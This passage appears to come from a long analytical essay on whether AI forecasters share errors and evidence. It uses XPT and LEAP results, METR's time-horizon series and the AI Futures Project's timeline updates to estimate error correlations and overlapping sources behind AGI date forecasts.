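| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than there was. The experts came closer, and averaging the two groups equally would have given 17%, which is less accurate than the experts' forecast alone.

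Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Because the errors run in opposite directions in the two fields, a correlation across both sets of questions keeps some of the shared error even after centring. Centring would remove that error if only the AI questions were used.

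Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, so their errors must have partly cancelled. Everybody was too low on four AI questions, which is compatible with that because r can differ a great deal between topics for the same group of people.

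The tournament's four stages of discussion also gave participants unusual opportunities to share evidence. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives October 31, 2022 as the day they stopped updating their forecasts. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so none of them, whatever they knew about language models, had seen how fast the field would move afterward.

### How little 38 questions can settle

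The standard error of a correlation r, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the true value, is roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 1) for n questions. For r = 0.5 and 38 questions, it is 0.75/6.08, or about 0.12, so the estimate is consistent with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.7. With only four questions, the standard error is 0.75/1.73, or about 0.43.

The standard error formula stops working with only four questions, as the table of XPT probabilities shows. Subtracting 1 from each probability gives the two groups' errors, which have a Pearson correlation of 0.97. The formula gives a standard error of 0.03 for this correlation, but Fisher's transformation, which works better for small samples, gives a 95% range of 0.13 to nearly 1. The 0.97 is also a correlation between group averages. Two individuals would have a lower correlation, because averaging removes most private mistakes.

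Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem. The 169 participants form 14,196 pairs, but all were scored on the same 38 outcomes, so one unusual outcome shifts thousands of the estimates at once.

Even 38 overstates the number of independent observations, because the rapid improvement of large language models after 2022 raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and also led to the Olympiad result. If the errors on four questions correlate at 0.6, their mean is only as informative as the mean of 4/(1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent questions. An analyst can group the questions by the development that decided them, weight each group equally, and then leave out one group at a time. If r drops from 0.8 to 0.4 without the language-model group, half of the estimate depended on that one development.

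The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario *AI 2027* with the events of 2025. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions it grades are about computing power. Averaging all 15 individually puts real progress at 75% of the predicted pace, while averaging within categories first gives 58–66%. The project prefers the second method because the first gives computing power almost half of the total weight.

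Noisy correlations for individual pairs need shrinking, or pulling towards the group average. Suppose 20 panelists answer 38 questions, and the correlations over all pairs average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.046, so real differences between pairs account for (0.06² − 0.046²)/0.06², or about 0.4, of the variance. A pair measured at 0.95 lies 0.10 above the average, and the analyst keeps 40% of that distance, which gives 0.89. Shrinking matters because small changes in correlation can greatly change the implied overlap. At an informedness of δ = 0.2, a correlation of 0.95 implies an overlap share of λ = 0.80, while 0.89 implies 0.56. With only four questions, the noise would be so large that every pair would end up at the average.

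### Seed questions

Risk analysts have long had to judge experts on questions that may never resolve, such as how often a dam will fail. In Roger Cooke's method from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert also answers seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the expert doesn't know them. Experts get more weight in the final answer if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should.

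The same answers can show whether the experts err together. Kevin Wilson studied this dependence in 2017 because most methods of pooling experts' answers treat the experts as independent. Studies of this kind often use about ten seed questions. With ten, the standard error on a correlation of 0.5 between two experts' errors is 0.25. Ten questions are therefore enough to detect two experts who always err together, but not to tell a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

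Seed questions about AI would have to ask about results that forecasters haven't seen, which is difficult when they all read the same announcements. A testing organisation could put questions about a new model to a panel a week before publishing its scores. The questions would resolve within a week, and 40 or 50 of them spread over a year would cover more than one surprise.

### Language models as a larger sample

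Language models can answer hundreds of old questions in an afternoon, so they allow a much larger test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for one probability on each of 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The pairwise Pearson correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, which average 0.77.

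Many of the questions had resolved before the models were trained, so the models may have learned some of the outcomes. Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three were extremely confident and right, and the average stayed at 0.78. All three also gave too much probability to "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and Pearson's coefficient ignores this bias. Including it, using the reported Brier scores and biases, raises the average only to about 0.78. The bias is small next to the models' other errors, so the choice of statistic makes little difference here.

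Three forecasters with r = 0.77 do as well as 1/(0.77 + 0.23/3), or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3. Asking three models is therefore not much better than asking one.

The overlap share λ inferred from the correlation depends on how informed the models were, which δ measures. The conversion formula turns r = 0.77 into λ = 0.77 if δ = 0.5, but only 0.08 if δ = 0.2. The Brier scores, which average 0.175 for the three models, allow a rough estimate of δ. If half of the questions resolved "yes", the outcomes had a variance of 0.25, so δ is about 1 − 0.175/0.25 = 0.3 and λ is about 0.46. If only 30% resolved "yes", δ falls to about 0.17 and λ comes out below zero, which is impossible. The formula assumes calibrated forecasters, and these models were not calibrated. The correlation is reliable, but it leaves the overlap share almost entirely uncertain.

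Spiro compares 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, citing *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014). That range was not measured on the same 568 questions, so it needs checking against the original data before anyone uses it as a benchmark. The conversion formula also limits which forecasters the range can describe. Calibrated forecasters can have r as low as 0.3 only if δ is at least 0.41, and r = 0.1 requires δ of at least 0.47. The Good Judgment estimates suggest that people who forecast political events a month or two ahead can be that well informed, but AGI forecasters probably aren't. For calibrated forecasters with δ = 0.2, r is at least 0.75, so a correlation of 0.8 among AGI forecasters would not be a sign of unusual copying.

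Spiro also tested whether human forecasters have begun to pick up the models' errors. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts (r = 0.20), but the outcomes lay in the same direction. After Spiro controlled for movement towards the outcomes, the models' separate influence was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't exclude a modest influence.

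A second comparison measured the bias of people and models in each of five subjects. Before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases were strongly correlated (r = 0.87), and on technology questions both people and models gave "yes" about 25 percentage points too much probability. After the release, the correlation disappeared (r = −0.28). Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but each correlation rests on five points and the later period has only eight technology questions, so the change could easily be chance. If Spiro is right, an AI model and a person who has never used one can share errors because both learned from the same writing.

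Newer models are better forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, in a Metaculus tournament, a team of the ten best bots scored 0.3 points per question below ten professional forecasters, a gap too small to be significant. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals. We would expect this if the extra bots added little separate evidence, but also if they were simply bad forecasters, and team scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

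### More recent AI forecasts

Outcomes are starting to come in for LEAP as well. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, its panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, already matching the 2030 forecast. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems because, as a reader pointed out beneath the article, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so a single problem changes the score by almost seven points. The forecasts also varied, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

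In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

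*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models can do tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures can be compared with the LEAP question only if they refer to 80% success, since a model's horizon at 50% is much longer. If the 80% figure has also reached days, all three groups will have been far too low, and because their medians were nearly identical, their errors will be too. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". This is a practical problem for the method, because it is hard to judge forecasters' errors against an outcome that depends on a changing test.

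*AI 2027* erred the other way for most of 2025. It predicted 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of the year, and the best model reached 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were also too high on that benchmark. Both sets of revenue forecasts were too low, although *AI 2027* missed only narrowly, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Two questions are far too few to estimate a correlation, but an analyst with a longer list would look for the same pattern of forecasts missing in the same direction.

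The time horizon grading shows that an error can depend on which forecast one scores. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' own model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on their published graph, which contained a mistake. A reader who had adopted the date from the graph would have inherited the mistake. By November 2026 the same group had been surprised in the opposite direction, because progress was faster than even its most aggressive model had predicted.

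The AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts have sometimes erred in opposite directions, so averaging forecasts across both groups may reduce error more than averaging within either one. Measuring the difference would require both groups to answer the same questions, and AI Digest's yearly survey would be a convenient place to ask them.

### Calibration and the baseline

Converting r to λ requires calibrated forecasters, and resolved questions can be used to test calibration. An October 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarised in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The collective forecasts broadly matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents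 gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified, but only 58% of those for revenue. An analyst should convert r to λ separately for each kind of question on which the forecasters were roughly calibrated, and leave the rest as error correlations.

The baseline is a bigger problem than calibration. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Relative to the information in those rules, the average forecaster's informedness, δ, was zero or less. The formula divides by δ, so it gives no answer in that case. A vaguer baseline makes δ positive again, but then the trend counts as evidence the forecasters share.

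### Whether the result carries over to AGI dates

The XPT's organisers hoped to learn whose long-run views to trust by scoring the short-run forecasts. The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Given this result, a good short-run score is so far no reason to prefer one participant's view of long-run risk. Short-run skill may still be relevant, because two things push any observed correlation towards zero. The participants were all about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups, and 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely. The result also concerns the risk of catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive, and two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2035 while disagreeing about whether it will be dangerous.

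It has even less bearing on error correlation, because equally accurate people may or may not make the same errors. If all 169 participants had made the same mistake about language models, their scores would be almost equal and so couldn't predict anyone's views, even though r would be close to 1.

Epoch AI reports a more direct test. About half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. On the five AI research benchmarks, this group had a mean score of −0.014, and those who gave later dates had a mean score of +0.059, where higher is better. With only a year of benchmark results, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The respondents were also a narrow group, since 90% expected such machines by 2040, and many people who give dates after 2050 never took the survey.

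The people with early dates did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores, which suggests that some of the same evidence or temperament influences both forecasts, but the link is loose. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Two people who disagree about this could make the same error on every benchmark question and still have very different errors on AGI.

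Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the XPT participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Four months of discussion with incentives to persuade did not materially change the forecasts of either the more worried or the less worried participants. The short-run questions therefore hardly touched on whatever divided the two groups over long-run risk, so errors on those questions carry little information about it.

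A simple model shows how much this can matter. Treat a forecaster's error on the date of AGI as the sum of two unrelated parts. One is the error in forecasting benchmark trends, with variance a², and the other is the error in judging what a given benchmark score means for general ability, with variance b². If two forecasters' errors correlate at r₁ on the first part and r₂ on the second, then their overall correlation is

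r = (a²r₁ + b²r₂) / (a² + b²).

Suppose resolved questions give r₁ = 0.8, and the two parts typically contribute errors of 4 and 8 years. If the forecasters reason separately about what benchmarks mean, with r₂ = 0.2, the overall correlation is (16 × 0.8 + 64 × 0.2)/80 = 0.32. If they have all absorbed the same view of what benchmarks mean, with r₂ = 0.9, it is 0.88. The measured r₁ is the same in both cases, but the overall correlation depends mostly on r₂, which nobody has measured, because that part of the error is larger.

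Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that many current forecasts fail at this second part. He compares projections from METR's chart and from *AI 2027* with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The real tasks that AI can complete are much shorter than projected, and at 80% success OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections did. If Naam is right, forecasters who take the chart at face value share an error that benchmark questions won't reveal, because they might all forecast the next benchmark score correctly. Questions about real research work would test for this error. LEAP's panelists and the AI Digest respondents already answer questions about revenue and hiring, which are a step in that direction.

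The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%. If he affirms it, both groups will have made another large error in the same direction. If he doesn't, both will look well calibrated, and we will learn almost nothing from the question about how much evidence they shared.

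## Tracing the evidence behind forecasters' stated reasons

Forecasters' errors on resolved questions reveal little about the judgments in their AGI forecasts that those questions don't test, such as what a benchmark score implies about general ability. Forecasters often explain these judgments in writing. An analyst who traces the explanations to their original evidence may find that forecasters who cite different articles all rely on the same chart.

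### Building a table of sources

The analyst first collects what each forecaster wrote to explain a particular AGI date, which may be a survey answer, a blog post, a comment or the documentation of a computer model. They record when each text was written, because people revise their forecasts and drop old reasons. Next, the analyst lists the sources each forecaster cites, including data, models and other people's opinions.

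The analyst then traces every source to its origin, meaning whoever took the measurement or made the judgement. For a newspaper story about a model, the analyst goes from the story to the model, then to its documentation, and then to where its makers got their data. Among the foundation officer's ten forecasters, the one who read a newspaper article and the one who extended the trend line both got their evidence from the same chart, so the analyst merges their sources. Two sources stay separate if they share only an organisation. For example, METR publishes both the time-horizon chart and a study of how much AI speeds up programmers, but a mistake in the chart's tasks would not affect the study.

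The finished table has a row for each forecaster, a column for each original source and a weight in each cell. The weight shows how far the forecaster's date would move if that source alone had come out differently, and the weights in each row add up to 1. A forecaster who mentions a chart only to dismiss it therefore gets a weight near zero for it. If only one forecaster has a piece of evidence, it gets its own column.

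### From the table to an overlap share

Let Sₖ be the shift away from the baseline date, in years, that source k supports on its own, and let wᵢₖ be the weight that forecaster i puts on it. The forecaster's total shift is Σₖ wᵢₖSₖ. If the sources are independent of one another, the covariance of forecasters i and j is

Cov(i, j) = Σₖ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ Var(Sₖ).

A column adds to the sum only if both forecasters have some weight in it. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the forecasts.

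Suppose two forecasters share one dataset, which the first weights at 0.6 and the second at 0.5. Each puts the remaining weight on a single private source, and every source has variance 1. The covariance of their forecasts is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The variances are 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the correlation is 0.30/√(0.52 × 0.50), or about 0.59.

This is a correlation between forecasts, not between errors. For calibrated and equally informed forecasters it equals the overlap share, λ, and these two are close to equally informed. The figure is an approximation when the weights differ, because two calibrated people who had both used the whole dataset would give it the same weight. The error correlation, r, also depends on what neither forecaster knows. With an informedness of δ = 0.2, an overlap share of 0.59 gives r of about 0.90.

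The result depends on how each forecaster's private weight is divided and on how much the sources vary. If the two forecasters spread their private weight over many small sources of 0.1 each, the private parts largely cancel and the correlation rises to 0.87. It would instead rise to 0.85 if the shared dataset had four times the variance of the private sources, as it might if it was the one surprising piece of news that year.

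The assumption most likely to fail is that sources are independent. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) drops it in a mathematical model of agreement between judges. In the model, the correlation between two judges depends on how many cues they use, how strongly the cues correlate, how the judges weight them and how consistently they apply the weights. Suppose two forecasters each average four sources, with none in common, and any two of the eight sources correlate at 0.5. If each source has a variance of 1, each average has a variance of (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625, the covariance between the averages is 0.5, and the forecasts correlate at 0.8. AI benchmarks behave somewhat like this, since a stronger model tends to score higher on most of them, so counting each benchmark as a separate source understates how much evidence forecasters share.

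Librarians have long used a simpler measure called bibliographic coupling, which counts the references that two papers share. If every forecaster weights their sources equally, the linear model reduces to a version of this measure, which divides the number of shared sources by the square root of the product of the two totals. The forecasters with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 have two sources each and share one, so their coupling is 1/√4 = 0.5. A program can compute this for thousands of documents, but the measure gives a chart mentioned in passing the same weight as one that determined the date.

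### METR's time-horizon series as a common input

METR's series is a good real example to trace because so many forecasts use it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* goes almost straight from the series to AGI, so nearly all the weight in the post's row belongs in the METR column. METR's January 2026 revision of the series showed faster growth. The author took the new rate to suggest a median of about three years to AGI, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

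The AI Futures Project's early forecasts concern the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists four main reasons, three of which are METR data: the revised series, results for three newly evaluated models, and a shorter estimate of the time in which the horizon doubles (from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland). The fourth is Kokotajlo's own judgement of a model, though he expresses it in METR's units. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

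The update also mentions the revenue of Anthropic's programming tool, the grading of *AI 2027* and the views of researchers at AI companies. It gives seven reasons in total, but the project called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

That evidence was noisy at the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Everyone who used the 12-hour figure in a model took on the same uncertainty.

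Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used the same series a few months earlier and revised his forecast in the opposite direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated doubling times of about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he had thought eight-hour horizons were possible by then, and models had not reached them. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

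### What changed when the AI Futures Project added other evidence

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. They added two methods, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

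The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

His estimate of 2 for present uplift lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study and the mean of 4 in an Anthropic staff survey. He also used Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. For the doubling time, he began with Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying a doubling about every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model raised this to about 3.5 months, and he chose five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. His published date therefore depends partly on a number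 that Greenblatt never published, so that part of the evidence cannot be traced further.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods start from different data but all set the same quantity in the same model, which is how much effective computing power an Automated Coder requires. A mistake in the model's forecast of how fast that power will grow would shift all three dates together. The authors also acknowledge that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

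Models can be common sources too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR researcher Thomas Kwa had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which has only eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa's forecast shares assumptions with the project's forecast, but someone who knew only that the project uses METR's data might take it for a separate check by METR.

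Forecasters may share less data than one would expect. Longterm Wiki has a copy of what appears to be Kwa's note, in which he objects that the original model is far too sensitive to the time horizon and says he prefers more direct measures such as uplift. A single parameter, which sets whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If the note is his, Kwa, a METR researcher, relied on METR's chart less than the AI Futures Project did.

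LEAP asked about the series in the same wave as AGI, which introduced it to forecasters who might never have used it. How much this affected their AGI dates depends on the order of the questions and on what they already believed, which their written reasons might show.

### Putting numbers in the table

The weights below are guesses, chosen to be roughly consistent with what Kokotajlo and Greenblatt wrote. Another analyst could reasonably choose others.

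| Forecast | METR's time-horizon series | Anthropic staff surveys | Company revenue | Greenblatt's own judgement | Other private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

If all sources have equal variance, Kokotajlo's spring forecast and Greenblatt's have a covariance of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.81. By August 2026 the correlation is 0.64, so the new methods reduced the overlap but did not remove it. If Kokotajlo had not mentioned the private estimate, the analyst would have put that 0.1 in a private column and calculated a correlation of 0.56.

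The table compares forecasts made up to a year apart, and by 2026 METR's series included new models and new tasks, so treating the series as a single source somewhat overstates the overlap. A stricter analysis would split the METR column into data both men had seen and data that came later. The table also goes out of date quickly. By November, Lifland and colleagues were naming METR's report on Anthropic as their biggest source, and that report would need its own column.

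### Naam's objection to the shared data

Ramez Naam, who argues that forecasters overestimate AI's ability in real work, pointed out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that other famous charts often use METR's concept and dataset. For example, people estimate time horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates for AI models. They can do this because, among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Benjamin Todd made a similar estimate from Anthropic's version of the index, and got tasks of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. *AI 2027* also used a METR-style scale. An analyst who sees these charts agree should count METR's measurements as evidence only once.

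Naam compares them with internal company data. At 80% success, AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

METR and the AI Futures Project had expected part of this gap. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that METR thought an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, and a factor of ten accounts for about 13 of those months. A forecaster who requires a one-year horizon before calling coding automated may already have allowed for the gap, so subtracting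 it again would count it twice. Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing more slowly is therefore more damaging, because a forecaster cannot correct for slower growth by raising the required horizon once.

The closest thing to a reply to Naam's post is the AI Futures Project's August update, which came out before it. The update acknowledges that time horizons are hard to interpret and gives the most weight to coding uplift instead. That answers the complaint about METR's scale, but the uplift method relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, and Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI. The AI Futures Project also suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias had increased over time.

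In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically and involve no work with other agents, and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. If he is right about the sample, the problem affects every forecast that uses METR's series, so an analyst needs to know how many forecasts use it.

Sceptics share sources as well. In May 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argued that METR's latest graph was no reason for panic, partly because an earlier graph by Naam showed that the model was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* used Naam's graph against people who extrapolate METR's series and the index. Naam, Marcus and Hanania have three separate rows in the table, but much of the sceptical evidence in those rows came through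 Naam.

### Shared mistakes as a tracer

A shared mistake can sometimes reveal a source that nobody cites. In *Integrating conflicting data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava introduced a way to use mistakes when merging databases that contradict one another. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful people working separately will often both reach the right answer but are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

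Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) illustrate this in *Data Fusion* with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources give the same, correct employer for three researchers and differ on the other two. The method gives a 92% probability that those two sources are independent. Another pair agrees on all five researchers, and three of the shared answers are wrong.

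For that second pair, suppose each source is right 40% of the time, each question has five possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 20% of its entries. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6/5 = 0.072. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.072 = 0.178. They give the same right answer with probability 0.16 if they are independent and 0.208 if one copies. Two shared right answers and three shared wrong ones are therefore about 25 times more likely if one source copies from the other. If copying and independence were equally likely beforehand, the probability of copying is 96%.

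A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying when the mistake is unusual. With five possible wrong answers, a single shared mistake raises the odds of copying by a factor of about 2.5, and with 100 the factor is about 34. An exact wrong figure for a company's revenue is therefore more useful for detecting copying than a vague claim that progress has doubled.

METR provided such a tracer in March 2026, when its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If a forecaster still uses an uncorrected figure in the summer, such as the 320 minutes that *Time Horizon 1.1* gave Claude Opus 4.5 in January, they took it from the January data or from someone who had. The figure therefore shows roughly how old their evidence is and links them to others who use it. The correction has little effect on AGI dates, because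 a 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at four months per doubling.

Rounding can make it impossible to tell which version of a figure a forecaster used. In April, Lee put GPT-5 at three hours. The January table listed it at 214 minutes, about three and a half hours. Lee's figure could be the corrected value or the January one rounded down.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method also fails when the common source is accurate, because the copies then contain no mistakes to share. It would miss forecasters who all quote METR's corrected figures, for example. Shared mistakes also don't easily show whether one person copied another or both copied a third. This matters little for estimating λ, since the evidence is the same either way, but it matters to an analyst who wants to drop the copier and keep the original. The survey mentions methods that use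 Twitter data on who follows and retweets whom, instead of inferring these relations from the answers. For AGI forecasters, links, co-authorship and acknowledgements could provide similar information.

### LEAP's written rationales

LEAP has one of the largest collections of written reasons for AI forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in its first three waves wrote 1.7 million words. The 339 experts wrote over 460,000 of these, in rationales that averaged 92 words, which works out to about 5,000 rationales, or roughly 15 per expert. Superforecasters wrote longer rationales, 47% of which exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% for experts.

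Murphy and colleagues used the corpus for a qualitative overview of the mechanisms that forecasters think will make AI progress fast or slow. This is different from tracing the forecasters' sources. Two panelists may both argue that electricity shortages will slow progress, one because of a government report and the other because of a conversation with an engineer.

Tracing the sources in the corpus would start with a random sample of rationales. Two readers would separately record the sources in each rationale and compare their lists. If a fifth of 500 rationales mentioned METR, the standard error of that share would be about two percentage points, or more if several rationales came from the same person. The main obstacle is that a 92-word rationale has room for only one or two sources, and many experts may name none. The first three waves are also of limited use for AGI dates, so the analyst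 would need the rationales from the eighth wave, which asked for those dates.

The survey also gave the panelists some evidence in common. When it asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, it showed them a figure of 2% for November 2024. That figure came from an early version of a paper whose later version estimated 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the figure shown but only 4.4 times the revised one. As with the outdated revenue figure in AI Digest's survey, anyone who forecast by multiplying the current value carried the error into their forecast, and their rationale might not mention the figure because it came with the question.

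### Where the trace goes wrong

People sometimes choose a date first and look for reasons afterwards. A panelist may say 2033 because their colleagues do, and then cite METR's chart because it is a respectable reason. The table will then put too much weight on METR and none on the colleagues. An analyst can check for this by looking for forecasters whose reasons changed a lot while their dates stayed the same, or whose dates moved without any new reason. Explicit models offer a better check, because anyone can change an input and see how far the date moves, as Kwa apparently did with the time-horizon parameter. Even then, the forecast may differ from the model's output, since some forecasters, such as Lifland, adjust their model's dates before publishing their own.

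Citations rarely record what forecasters learn from each other in conversation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thanks Greenblatt for discussion and help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. She works at METR. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the AI Futures Project's office is one floor above METR's in Berkeley. A commenter who appears to be Greenblatt, writing under a copy of the AI Futures Project's post *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), described his own medians by comparing them with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He first placed himself between the two, then decided on reflection that he was close to Lifland. These people may well have formed their views separately before discussing them, but their published sources can't show whether they did.

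An analyst can add a column for shared discussion and test how much it could matter. If two forecasters share no other source, and each puts a weight of 0.2 on the discussion and the rest on one private source, their correlation is only 0.06. With a weight of 0.4, it is 0.31. The analyst can therefore safely leave out conversation that only confirms what people already thought, but not conversation that supplies nearly half of a forecast.

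Forecasters can also draw opposite conclusions from the same source. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from Wharton that fitted curves to METR's graph in early 2026 and predicted that growth would level off. The next model did not follow the predicted curve. The team relied on METR's graph as much as the people who extended it in a straight line. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed in 2025 about how the trend would continue. Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance that horizons would soon grow much faster than exponentially, and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

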